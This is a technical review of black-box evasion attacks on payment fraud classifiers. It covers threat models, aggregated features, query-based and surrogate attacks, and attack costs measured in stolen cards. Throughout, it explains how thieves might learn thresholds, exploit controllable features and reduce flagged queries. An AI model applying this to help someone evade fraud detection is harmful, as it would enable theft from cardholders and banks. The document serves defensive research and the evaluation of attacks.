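# Black-box attacks on payment fraud classifiers and how well each kind fits

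## What does a transaction fraud classifier see, and what does an attacker see of it?

A payment fraud classifier is a statistical model that estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Banks and their payment processors train these models on past payments whose outcome they know, and use the scores to decide which payments to treat as suspicious. A transaction-level fraud classifier scores one payment at a time, using that payment and the history around it. In a black-box attack, someone who does not know the classifier's internals tries to get fraud past it.

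This report mostly concerns unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal pays with someone else's card or account. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) puts worldwide losses on payment cards at $33.41 billion for 2024, on card volume of $51.92 trillion, or about 6 cents in every $100. For cards issued in the European Economic Area, the EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, reports losses of €1.329 billion in 2024, 29% more than the year before. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports losses of £594.9 million on British cards in 2025 across 3.78 million cases, including £423.5 million from remote purchases, mostly online, made with stolen card details.

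### The path of one payment

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a five-layer system modelled on the one run by their industrial partner, the payments company Worldline. Suppose someone types stolen card details into an online shop and asks to pay 120 euros. The first layer, the terminal, runs conventional security checks within a few milliseconds: whether the card is active, whether the balance and the spending limit cover the amount, how many attempts the user has made and, for chip cards, whether the PIN is right. The second layer is a set of blocking rules, if-then statements that investigators write by hand and that use only the information in the request. The real rules are confidential, but a realistic one would deny any internet payment from an unsecured website. If the request clears both layers, the bank authorises it.

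The bank then computes features from the card's history and adds them to the payment data. Two more layers use the combined data. Scoring rules, also hand-written, assign a risk score to patterns that investigators already know, such as 0.95 for a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. The classifier estimates a probability of fraud from all the features at once, and can pick up combinations that no investigator has written down.

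In the last layer, human investigators take the riskiest payments, phone the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. When they find a fraud, the bank blocks the card immediately, and the investigators usually check the card's other recent payments. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes the same five layers and adds that some recent systems skip the investigator for payments with very high scores and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message.

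In this arrangement the classifier scores a payment too late to stop it, but it protects the card against the next one. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler setup, in which the rules and the model together return a single verdict and a bad verdict blocks both the payment and the card. People who test a live system need to find out which description fits it, because under the first one a thief may already have the goods by the time the classifier raises an alert.

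The investigators' verdicts also become training data. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the bank updates the classifier once a day, usually in the evening, when enough verdicts have come in. The verdicts cover only a small fraction of payments. Any other payment has no label until the cardholder disputes it, or until enough time has passed (a month, say) for the bank to count it as genuine. A fraud that nobody notices therefore enters the training data as a genuine payment.

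### Raw and aggregated features

A raw feature is a value in the payment itself, such as its amount, its time or the merchant's country. An aggregated feature is a value that the bank computes from past payments, such as the card's total over seven days. Banks can also aggregate over the terminal, meaning the shop's side of the payment. For example, they can count how many payments the shop took that day or how many of its recent payments turned out to be fraudulent.

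Aggregated features make up most of what many classifiers use. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues built detectors for bank transfers with the help of banking experts, using three sets of features. One set contains a single raw feature, the amount, and 26 aggregated ones. These include the number and sum of the customer's transfers over the past hour, day and month, the customer's mean amount, how far the new transfer is from that mean, and whether the receiving account is new to the customer.

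An invented example shows how such numbers arise. A card has five earlier payments: 40, 35 and 20 euros over the past two weeks, 25 euros yesterday at 18:00, and 30 euros today at 09:00. Their mean is 30 euros. The new payment, made today at 14:00, is 120 euros. That is close to the average card fraud in Belgium, which was €129 according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026). The bank counts and totals the payments over the last 24 hours, including the new one, and measures the new payment's distance from the mean of the five earlier payments. The table gives the results, along with two variations.

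| New payment | Payments in last 24 hours | Total over last 24 hours | Distance from the card's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| €120 at 14:00 | 3 | €175 | €90 |
| €120 at 20:00 | 2 | €150 | €90 |
| €40 at 14:00 | 3 | €95 | €10 |

Moving the payment from 14:00 to 20:00 puts yesterday's 25-euro payment outside the window, which lowers the count and the total but doesn't change the distance from the mean. Cutting the amount to 40 euros lowers the total and the distance from the mean but doesn't change the count. Every feature in the table depends on both the new payment and what the cardholder did earlier.

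The new payment then becomes part of the card's history. Once the 120 euros have gone through, the card's mean rises from 30 to 45 euros. If the thief spends another 120 euros at 15:00, the distance from the mean shrinks to 75 euros, but the day's count rises to 4 and its total to 295 euros. The mean jumps this much because the history is short. On a card with two hundred earlier payments averaging 30 euros, the same purchase would raise the mean only to 30.45 euros (6,120 euros over 201 payments).

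### Scores, thresholds and review

The classifier turns the list of features into a score between 0 and 1, and the bank acts on payments that score above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5, which would pick out the payments more likely to be fraudulent than not, is usually a poor choice because fraud is so rare. Carminati and colleagues put the usual share of fraud in banking data at 0.1% to 1%. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, lists 0.17% for the most widely used public set of card payments and 3.5% for a set of online purchases.

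Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 2,000 (0.2%) of them fraudulent, and its staff can review the 10,000 (1%) with the highest scores. Even if the classifier ranked every fraud above every genuine payment, only 20% of the reviewed payments would be frauds. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average score in the reviewed group equals the share of frauds in it, so the threshold, which is the lowest score in the group, cannot exceed 0.2. This limit would be lower if the classifier left some frauds out of the group.

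Costs support the same conclusion. If a check costs the bank 6 euros and a missed fraud costs 120, checking is worthwhile once the probability of fraud exceeds 6/120, or 5%.

The number of alerts that investigators can check often limits how many a bank raises before cost does. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues define the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the largest number that the investigators can check. They add that investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may start to ignore them when too many prove false. An allowance of 1% is therefore generous, and a smaller one means a higher threshold. Real systems raise alerts as payments arrive, without waiting to rank the whole day's, so in practice the bank needs to set a threshold in advance that yields about the right number.

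The threshold's value is a poor guide to how strict a bank is. Developers commonly add copies of frauds to the training data or remove genuine payments from it so that frauds make up enough of it for the model to learn from, and this inflates the scores. The share of payments that a bank flags is a better basis for comparing two systems.

### The models

Three types of model recur in the research: random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. The first two combine many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day's total exceeds 150 euros. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the trees' answers. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear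 functions, and training adjusts the weights.

Zeng and colleagues describe gradient-boosted trees, in particular the XGBoost package, as a common production choice for fraud detection. Carminati and colleagues list neural networks among the most used techniques but say random forests perform best in this field. The gap between the two can be very small on ordinary fraud. On the synthetic card payments that Lunghi and colleagues used, a random forest caught 82% of frauds and a neural network caught 81%. Those data contained equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, which makes the task easier than it is at a bank.

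### The attacker's side

Evasion means getting a trained model to classify a fraudulent transaction as genuine, whereas poisoning means tampering with the model's training data. Researchers measure evasion in two ways that can give very different results. The evasion rate is the share of submitted frauds that the detector lets through. The attack detection rate is the share of victims for whom the detector catches at least one fraud. If a thief makes ten payments on one card and the detector catches only the last, the evasion rate is 90%, but the attack detection rate for that victim is 100%.

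Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a payment into three groups. The attacker can set controllable features, such as the amount. Known features, such as the card number, are visible to the attacker but cannot be set. The attacker can neither see nor set unknown features, such as the card's earlier payments. In the example above, the thief chooses the 120 euros and the hour and can read the card number, but doesn't know that the card's mean is 30 euros. The distance of 90 euros is partly controllable and partly unknown, since the thief sets the amount but cannot see the mean.

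The grouping also depends on the attacker. Carminati and colleagues assume a criminal who has infected the victim's device or stolen their online banking login, and who can therefore read a month of past transactions, 18 on average. This criminal knows the customer's mean but still wouldn't see the history of the shop's terminal.

Attackers also differ in what they learn from an attempt. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's numerical score, while in a decision-based attack they see only whether the system accepts or declines. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, sort published attacks by this distinction and call decision-only access the most realistic setting for many commercial machine-learning services. A card thief normally sees only the decision, and a decline may come from the balance check or a blocking rule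 rather than the classifier.

Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Carminati and colleagues break the attacker's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the way the bank computes its features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and the victim's past transactions. Their white-box attacker has all five. Their grey-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features and has a month of the victim's history. Their black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector or its training data, but has the same month of history and a set of transactions from elsewhere, such as an old leak or another bank's records. The black-box attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* may know how the bank computes its features and what general kind of model it uses, but has neither the trained parameters nor the card's history. Two success rates for "black-box" attacks may therefore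 come from attackers with quite different resources.

Whatever the attacker knows, the transaction they produce must be feasible, meaning it could exist in the payment system and its features are consistent with each other. A record with an amount of 120 euros, a daily count of 1 and a daily total of 175 euros is not feasible, because the total for a single payment of 120 euros must be 120.

Researchers have proposed four families of black-box attack. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits inputs to the classifier and uses its responses to adjust the next input until one passes. In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains a stand-in for the classifier, called a surrogate model, finds inputs that fool it, and relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. In a mimicry attack, the attacker makes fraud resemble genuine behaviour, without needing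 a copy of the classifier. In a reinforcement learning attack, a program tries transactions, receives a reward whenever one passes, and learns which choices get transactions through.

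## What makes attacking a fraud classifier different from attacking an image classifier?

Researchers designed most black-box attacks for image classifiers. The attacker alters a picture slightly until the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which a model labels a picture of a panda a gibbon after tiny changes to some of the pixels. The attacker sees the whole input, can change any part of it and can try thousands of versions before using one.

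A fraudster with a stolen card has much less freedom than someone attacking an image classifier. Lunghi and colleagues listed the differences in 2023. Their paper *FRAUD-RLA* builds them into a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

### The fraudster's threat model

A fraudster cannot test a payment without making it, so every query is an attempted fraud on a real card. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, similarly argue that when a system filters out bad inputs, a flagged query hurts the attacker far more than an accepted one, because it can lead to a suspended account. They ran five decision-based attacks on an image classifier, which flagged at least half of the queries in each attack. The most efficient attack made a median of 328 queries per image, of which 244 were flagged. If a thief lost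 one card per flag, perfecting a single payment would use up 244 cards. Payments have far fewer features than pictures have pixels, so the real number could be much lower, but very few thieves could spare anywhere near 244 cards.

Cards cost money to obtain, and banks block them, so the thief has to balance exploration (using cards to find out what passes) against exploitation (repeating what has already passed). Malware authors have an easier task, since a file that gets past a detector can infect any number of devices that run the same detector. A payment that passes on one card may fail on the next because the cards have different histories. Acceptance is also an unreliable signal because, as Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023, investigators may review an accepted payment later and block the card.

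These difficulties depend on how many cards the attacker has, as the same paper acknowledges. An attacker with unlimited cards could use each one once, which would remove the problem of late feedback. They could also estimate how card histories vary. The paper leaves open how many cards an attacker needs to be a realistic threat.

Aggregated features hide much of the model's input from the attacker. The attackers that Carminati and colleagues studied could read the victim's past transactions, but Lunghi and colleagues object that this requires infecting the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, so few criminals could do it at scale. The objection is stronger for cards than for online banking, where a stolen login also gives access to the account's history. Lunghi (2025), a doctoral thesis, offers some evidence from industry for cards. It models fraudsters'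 choices using real payment data and finds that they know little about the cards they steal.

Labelled data are also scarce. To train a surrogate, an attacker usually needs past payments marked as genuine or fraudulent, which banks rarely release. Mimicry needs only genuine payments, which are easier to get because almost any random sample of payments is mostly genuine.

Banks also keep retraining the model, because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues questioned the common assumption among researchers that an attack can run fast enough for retraining not to matter. They argued that late feedback, a small stock of cards and automatic limits on how often a card can pay all slow the attacker down. In *FRAUD-RLA* they were more cautious, writing that retraining may be too slow to stop an attack, but that a pattern the attacker has found may stop working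 after an update. If the bank updates its classifier daily, an attacker who needs a week to find a pattern learns from about seven slightly different models.

An image attack starts from a picture and tries to stay close to it, but a thief can make up a payment from scratch and has no reason to make it resemble an earlier one. The thief cares about the money, so cutting a payment from 120 euros to 40 to get it past the classifier costs 80 euros. *FRAUD-RLA* calls image attacks very inefficient in this setting because they use queries to preserve a similarity the thief doesn't need. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested this and found that drawing payments at random did better than every published attack they tried, once they applied the limits specific to fraud.

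A common rule in computer security is to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system. The threat model of Lunghi and colleagues instead assumes that the attacker can't get the trained parameters, because they doubt that anyone could steal them often enough to cause large losses. We think this is reasonable for estimating how much card theft could cost a bank overall. A bank that wants to know the most that an insider could do still needs to assume full knowledge of the system.

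### Why an attacker can't just edit the aggregated features

Standard attack algorithms change the numbers that the model receives, but a fraudster can only make payments, and the bank computes most of those numbers. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation*, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes one space that attackers can manipulate and another that the model uses and attackers cannot access.

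The card in the earlier example has payments of 25 euros yesterday at 18:00 and 30 euros today at 09:00. If the thief tries to spend 120 euros at 14:00, the 24-hour total becomes 175 euros. An algorithm might report that the payment would pass if that total were 100 euros, but no 120-euro payment can produce that total, because the total includes the payment itself.

Now suppose the algorithm sets the total to 130 euros instead. That would require earlier payments of exactly 10 euros within the window. If the cardholder buys nothing else, a 120-euro payment on this card can produce only three totals: 175 euros now, 150 euros after 18:00 today and 120 euros after 09:00 tomorrow. A record can therefore be consistent in itself, with a total larger than the payment, and still be impossible to produce with the card that the thief holds.

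Some targets are possible but impractical to reach. Suppose that, to make a 120-euro payment look normal, the algorithm sets the payment's distance from the card's mean to only 10 euros. To raise the mean from 30 euros to 110, the thief would first have to get 40 payments of 120 euros each past the bank, or 4,800 euros of fraud.

Carminati and colleagues describe the same obstacle for bank transfers. After running a standard algorithm, the attacker would have to find a raw transaction that the bank's processing turns into the desired record, and often none exists. They also tested attacks without this obstacle, assuming an insider who can write aggregated records straight into the bank's system. Two of the three algorithms they tried fooled the neural network more than 98% of the time, but needed large changes to the features. The third succeeded 12% of the time. These figures measure how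 easily someone can fool a network by editing its inputs, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker who can only make transactions as a customer could do.

Raw features have constraints as well. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a card type that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, which an algorithm can easily produce if it treats every field as a continuous number. Their benchmark counts how many altered records remain feasible.

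### Does the payment have to look normal to a person?

Image attackers keep their changes small because they assume a person might look at the result. Lunghi and colleagues argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that imperceptibility "should not be part of the attackers' goal" in card fraud. Investigators see only a few suspicious payments, so an attacker only needs to get past the automatic checks.

Cartella and colleagues take the opposite view. Since fraud systems often pass risky cases to people, they designed attacks that avoid changing the fields that people are likely to check. They replaced the usual measure of distance between the original record and the altered one with a weighted measure, in which each field's weight is

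α*h* + β[(1 − *h*)(1 − *v*) + *hv*].

Here *h* is 1 if people check the field and 0 if they don't, *v* is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 0.5, a change to an unchecked field of importance 0.9 has a weight of 0.05, while the same change to a checked field has a weight of 0.95. The algorithm therefore tends to change fields that matter to the model but that people don't check.

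They tested the idea on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 fields each, treating the rejected applications as frauds. With the new measure, one attack changed 214 checked fields instead of 592, a drop of 64%, and two others changed about 16% fewer. However, the researchers assumed which ten fields people would check, and no human reviewers took part. The experiment shows that an attack can avoid certain fields, but not whether this would fool anyone.

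They also sent 44 altered frauds to a real production system, which they could not describe for confidentiality reasons. The system accepted six automatically, "bypassing the human check". These six seem to us to support Lunghi and colleagues. The model scored the six as safe, so they skipped human review and it didn't matter how they would have looked to a reviewer. The paper gives no figures on whether reviewers let through any of the other 38.

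Carminati and colleagues estimate that a bank usually has the staff to inspect about 1% of its transactions, and their experiments count the 1% with the highest scores as fraud. If an attacker could make fraudulent payments score just like genuine ones, each would have about a 1% chance of review. If those chances are independent, investigators would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of ten such payments on one card.

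Looking normal might still help a payment that lands in the top 1%, but probably not much. In the system Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators phone the cardholder, who will say the payment isn't theirs however ordinary it looks. With a loan application, the applicant is the suspected fraudster, so the reviewer has to judge the form itself. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, since Cartella and colleagues report their detailed results on loans.

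The argument in *FRAUD-RLA* leaves out the cardholders, who can see every payment on their statements. Their reports of fraud take several days to reach the bank, according to a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and co-authors. A payment that resembles the cardholder's own spending may go unnoticed for longer, which gives the thief more time to use the card. So we agree with Lunghi and colleagues about investigators, but we think imitating the cardholder's habits still helps somewhat if the thief plans to use the card for more than a few days.

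### The *FRAUD-RLA* scorecard

Lunghi and colleagues use their threat model to grade families of attack on six criteria. They ask whether an attack

- works without knowledge of the classifier's internals;
- avoids wasting effort on looking natural to people;
- works without an original input to modify;
- copes with features that the attacker can't see;
- manages the balance between exploration and exploitation;
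- works without a training set.

Query-based attacks meet the first and last criteria and fail the other four. Surrogate attacks meet the criteria on internals and on exploration, because the attacker learns before using any cards. They fail the one on the training set and partly meet the remaining three. Mimicry meets the criteria on internals, looking natural and exploration, and partly meets the others. Earlier attacks designed for fraud, including the one by Carminati and colleagues, are scored separately. They meet the first three criteria and the one on exploration, fail the one on hidden features, and score between "no" and "partially" on the training set. *FRAUD-RLA*, the reinforcement learning attack that the paper proposes, meets all six criteria.

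The scorecard is a set of claims about how attacks are designed, and experiments on fraud data can check them. We have some reservations about using it as a ranking:

- The researchers who chose the criteria also designed the attack that comes out on top.
- Reinforcement learning attacks in general have no row, although the paper discusses examples from malware and cross-site scripting (injecting malicious code into web pages). It says that these start from existing malicious code and assume that a successful attack can be reused, so they would probably do badly on at least two criteria. Without a row for them, the scorecard can't show how much of *FRAUD-RLA*'s advantage comes from reinforcement learning and how much from adapting it to fraud.
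- The good mark that surrogate attacks get on exploration assumes that the attacker already has data. An attacker can also build a surrogate by querying the target, and the 2023 paper explains why this would be hard with a limited number of cards.
- All six criteria count equally, although an attack that needs a few thousand old payments and one that needs thousands of stolen cards are very different propositions.

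### What an attack costs

The most important things to compare between attacks are the data the attacker needs beforehand, access to the victim's history, the number of cards used up, the time taken, and the risk of being caught. A surrogate attack needs a lot of data but may use few cards. A query-based or reinforcement learning attack can start with no data but uses up cards while it learns. Mimicry needs a sample of genuine payments, plus the victim's history if the attacker wants to imitate a particular customer.

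According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), research on decision-based attacks has mostly assumed that every query costs the same. Debenedetti and colleagues instead propose a formula that counts a small cost for every query and adds a much larger one for each flagged query. For a card thief, the larger cost is roughly the price of a replacement card plus some added risk of arrest.

The number of frauds a thief can expect from each card is easy to estimate. Suppose the bank catches each fraud with probability *d*, independently of the others, and blocks the card as soon as it catches one. The thief gets at least one success with probability 1 − *d*, at least two with probability (1 − *d*)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of successes per card:

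(1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + (1 − *d*)³ + … = (1 − *d*)/*d*

This assumes that a caught payment fails. If the classifier scores payments only after the bank has authorised them, the caught payment also goes through, and the expected number of successful payments rises by one, to 1/*d*.

| Chance of catching each fraud (*d*) | Successes per card if the caught payment fails | Successes per card if it goes through | Cards per 100 successes if the caught payment fails |
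|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 67 |
| 0.77 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 335 |

These three values of *d* correspond to success rates that Lunghi and colleagues measured for simple mimicry attacks on a random forest. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time when the attacker controlled every feature, 60% when the attacker couldn't see the card's aggregated features, and 23% when the attacker couldn't see the terminal's either.

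If caught payments fail, a thief making 120-euro payments would expect to take about 737 euros per card at the lowest catch rate in the table, 180 at the middle rate and 36 at the highest. A thief who pays more than the expected take for a card loses money on average. Stopping caught payments before they go through cuts the thief's expected successes from 1.3 per card to 0.3 at the highest catch rate, but makes little difference at the lowest.

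Under the same assumptions, an evasion rate of 86% gives an attack detection rate of 78%, the probability that the bank would catch at least one of ten payments on a card.

In practice the probability of capture is not constant. Each payment raises the card's count and total for the day, so later payments are often riskier. Cardholders report frauds that the classifier misses, and spending limits stop some cards early. If a card lasts for at most five payments, the expected number of successes falls from 6.1 to 3.3 at *d* = 0.14 but hardly changes at *d* = 0.77. An attacker may learn to lower *d* from one card to the next, and the cards lost while learning are part of the attack's cost.

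## Can an attacker find a way through by querying the classifier?

The best-known query-based attacks come from image research. Score-based methods lower the classifier's score step by step, and decision-based methods trace the boundary between inputs that pass and inputs that don't. Both work very well on images. Whether a card thief could use them depends on what the thief loses with each query and on whether the answer to one query helps with the next.

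### Following the score

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, adapted a strong white-box attack so that it needs only the model's scores. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes. ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, estimates the gradient by trial. For feature number *i*, the attacker submits the input once with that feature slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered, and computes

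ĝᵢ ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here *x* is the input, *e*ᵢ picks out feature *i*, and *h* is the step size, which was 0.0001 in the experiments. The function *f* measures how far the attack is from success. For a fraud model with score *p*, it would be log *p* − log(1 − *p*). The logarithms help because well-trained models often give one class almost all of the probability.

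The algorithm picks a feature at random, estimates the slope of *f* along it, moves the feature in the direction that lowers *f*, and repeats. A full gradient takes two queries per feature, or 24,576 for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, so ZOO updates only a small batch of pixels at a time. Payments have far fewer features. The public card data that Lunghi and colleagues used for *FRAUD-RLA* have 30, so a full gradient would take 60 queries.

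Suppose a bank scales amounts so that 1 stands for €1,000, which makes *h* equal to 10 cents. A payment of €120 scores 0.30. If the score is 0.30003 at €120.10 and 0.29997 at €119.90, the slope is 0.00006/0.0002, or 0.3 per €1,000. Cutting the payment by €100 should lower the score by about 0.03. The attacker can work this out only if the system reports scores to five decimal places. The commercial image detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked returns a grade from 1 to 5, which would hide such a small change.

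*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use the gradient. The algorithm changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the score of the correct class falls relative to its nearest rival. It then tries another square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule that halves the changed area eight times over a run of 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method. Squares suit neural networks that scan pictures with small filters. The columns of a payment record have no spatial layout, so a version for payments would have to change a few features at random and would probably lose some of that efficiency.

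Score-based attacks have two further problems with payments. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system would return its scores. They add that these attacks start from the bad input and improve it gradually, so the system flags almost every query. Estimating one full gradient for a declined payment could use up 60 cards.

With two classes, an attack in *ZOO* succeeds once the fraud score falls below 0.5. A payment scoring 0.30 would count as a success, but a bank with a threshold of 0.1 would still flag it. An attacker who can see scores therefore also needs to learn the threshold, either from a leak or by watching which payments the bank flags.

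### Walking along the boundary

Decision-based attacks start from an input that the classifier already accepts and move it towards the one the attacker wants. For an image, the aim is a picture that looks like the original. For a payment, the attacker might start from a 5-euro purchase that passes and move towards a 120-euro purchase that doesn't. The closer an accepted purchase gets to that target, the more money the attacker gains, so these algorithms are more useful for fraud than the image version suggests.

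The oldest of them, Boundary Attack, tries a small random move that brings the current input closer to the target. It keeps the move if the classifier still accepts the result and discards it otherwise. The original version needed more than 100,000 queries to find very small changes to large images.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, saw the discarded moves as a waste, because a rejection also shows where the boundary lies. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

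1. A binary search between the accepted input and the target finds a point on the boundary. The algorithm tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats.
2. From the boundary point *x*, the algorithm takes *n* small steps in random directions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, queries the classifier after each, and averages the results:

   (1/*n*) [φ(*x* + δ*u*₁)*u*₁ + φ(*x* + δ*u*₂)*u*₂ + … + φ(*x* + δ*u*ₙ)*u*ₙ]

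Here δ is the step length, and φ is +1 if the classifier accepts the input and −1 if it doesn't. Accepted directions add to the average and rejected ones subtract from it, so the result points into the accepted region.
3. The algorithm jumps in that direction, halving the jump until it lands on an accepted input, and starts the next round from there.

The second step uses most of the queries. The first round takes 100 random steps and round *t* takes 100√*t*, so five rounds use about 840 queries on random steps alone.

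### From queries to cards

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report results after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries per image and stop at 25,000. On ImageNet, the median distance from the original picture was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. Debenedetti and colleagues later found that the classifier flagged about 54% of HopSkipJump's queries. With *d* = 0.54, the yardstick from the previous section gives

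(1 − *d*)/*d* = 0.46/0.54 ≈ 0.85

accepted payments per card. A budget of 1,000 queries would therefore mean 540 declined payments and as many blocked cards, and the full 25,000 would mean 13,500. That is the price of perfecting a single payment.

Debenedetti and colleagues also counted how many queries three attacks needed to bring half of the pictures within a distance of 10 of the originals. The last two columns convert these counts into cards, assuming each flagged query uses up one card.

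| Attack | Queries | Flagged queries (cards lost) | Accepted queries per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 0.19 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 0.96 |

These counts come from images with well over 100,000 pixel values, and an attack on a payment with a handful of controllable features should need far fewer queries. If someone adapted HopSkipJump to payments, cut the random steps to 10 per round, and allowed seven queries for each binary search and one for each jump, five rounds would take 90 queries. If the same share were flagged, that would use up about 49 cards.

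Counting only the cards slightly understates what the attack gains, because each accepted payment is itself a successful fraud. In the 1,000-query example, 460 payments go through. If each were worth 120 euros, the thief would take 55,200 euros, or about 102 euros per card. In the previous section, simple mimicry yielded about 180 euros per card at a 60% success rate and 36 euros at 23%.

A boundary search can hardly avoid having about half its queries fail, because a yes-or-no answer is most informative when both answers are equally likely. A thief who already knew a kind of payment that passes 80% of the time would get four successes per card by repeating it, and would lose money by returning to the boundary to learn more.

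### Making declined queries rarer

Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reduce the number of flagged queries with an idea from a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. With only one egg, the highest floor from which it won't break can be found by starting at the bottom and going up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker can start with a transaction the classifier accepts and change it in small steps towards the target until one is flagged.

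If the range has 10,000 steps, a binary search takes about 14 queries, and the classifier flags about seven of them. Moving one step at a time takes up to 10,000 queries and triggers one flag. A coarse pass followed by a fine one takes up to 200 queries and triggers two flags.

The test of this idea on the commercial image detector used RayS, the attack behind the 244 flagged queries in the previous section. Creeping cut the median number of flagged queries from 172 to 79, while the total number of queries rose from 225 to 311. Under Facebook's published rules, which restrict an account after seven violations, an attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. If a bank blocks a card at the first detected fraud, the attacker would need 79 cards instead of 172.

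HopSkipJump gained much less. The modified version made 1.56 times fewer flagged queries but about 1,400 times more accepted ones. Based on the counts in the table, that is around 610 lost cards and more than 1.1 million accepted payments. A thief who could already get that many payments accepted would not need the attack.

*Rewriting the Budget* covers the cases in between, where a flagged query costs a fixed multiple *c* of an accepted one. Its search tests a point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way from the accepted end to the flagged end. This is ordinary binary search when *c* is 1, and it tests a quarter of the way along when *c* is 3. When *c* is 1,000, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method. The method also takes its random steps from a point further inside the accepted region, so that fewer of them are flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight in the average. Its total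 costs were up to 40% lower than those of earlier attacks. With a 40% saving, HopSkipJump would still need more than 570 cards instead of 953.

Both papers assign a small cost to each accepted query, such as a post that counts towards a daily limit. For a card thief, an accepted payment is usually a gain, so its cost is negative. With a negative cost, the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues gives the lowest total cost when the thief makes as many accepted payments as possible, which is ordinary fraud with no search. Reducing flagged queries matters only if the thief expects to learn something that will work on later cards.

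### Every card has its own boundary

A search like this probably teaches the thief little about later cards. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi et al.) notes that estimating the boundary takes full knowledge of the input, and the boundary moves with each card's history, which is hidden from the thief.

A simple classifier might flag any payment that brings a card's 24-hour total above 200 euros. The card in the earlier examples has spent 55 euros in the past 24 hours, so the highest payment that passes is 145 euros. A card that has spent 160 euros can pass only 40. A thief who found the limit on the first card and then tried 140 euros on the second would have the payment flagged and lose the card.

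Searching on a single card doesn't work either, because each accepted payment changes the card's history. If the thief tries 100 euros on the first card, the payment passes and the total rises to 155 euros. The limit for the next payment is then 45 euros, so a try at 125 euros fails, even though it would have passed if tried first.

A large stock of stolen cards makes the attack harder in one respect. Several hundred cards would normally come from many banks, each with its own classifier and threshold, so the thief would be averaging answers from different models. The average may not match any one model's boundary.

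Late feedback is also hard to interpret. If the thief has made several payments by the time the card stops working, they can't tell which one caused the block.

Delays also add up, because each step of a binary search has to wait for the previous answer. If answers take a day, one round of the small version above would take nine days, with seven for the search steps, one for a batch of random steps spread over many cards, and one for the jump. Five rounds would take 45 days, and a bank that updates its model daily would replace it about 45 times in that period.

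Finally, an attacker who has found a payment that passes for one card needs about the same number of queries again for the next. Lunghi and colleagues attribute this to the search being local. With images, an attacker can run a new search for each target because the search happens before the attack.

### Tree models

The convergence results behind *ZOO* assume that the score changes smoothly with the input. The analysis of HopSkipJump assumes this too, and also that the score has a definite slope at the boundary. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which banks commonly use, meet neither condition, because their scores stay flat until a feature crosses one of the cut points in the trees, and then jump.

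Suppose a boosted model has 200 cut points on the amount, spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 euros. In the earlier example, ZOO compares the scores at €119.90 and €120.10. The chance that a cut point lies in that 20-cent gap is about 200 × 0.20/1,000, or 4%. Otherwise, the estimated slope is exactly zero and the attacker learns nothing. If there is a cut point in the gap and the score jumps by 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.05 per euro. Taken literally, cutting the payment by 20 euros would then lower the score by 1, the whole scale.

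The problem is mainly the step size. If the attacker compares payments 20 euros above and below a given amount, the gap contains eight cut points on average, and the estimated slope is rough but usable. Random search in the style of Square Attack can also cross the flat stretches if its changes are large enough, since it never computes a slope.

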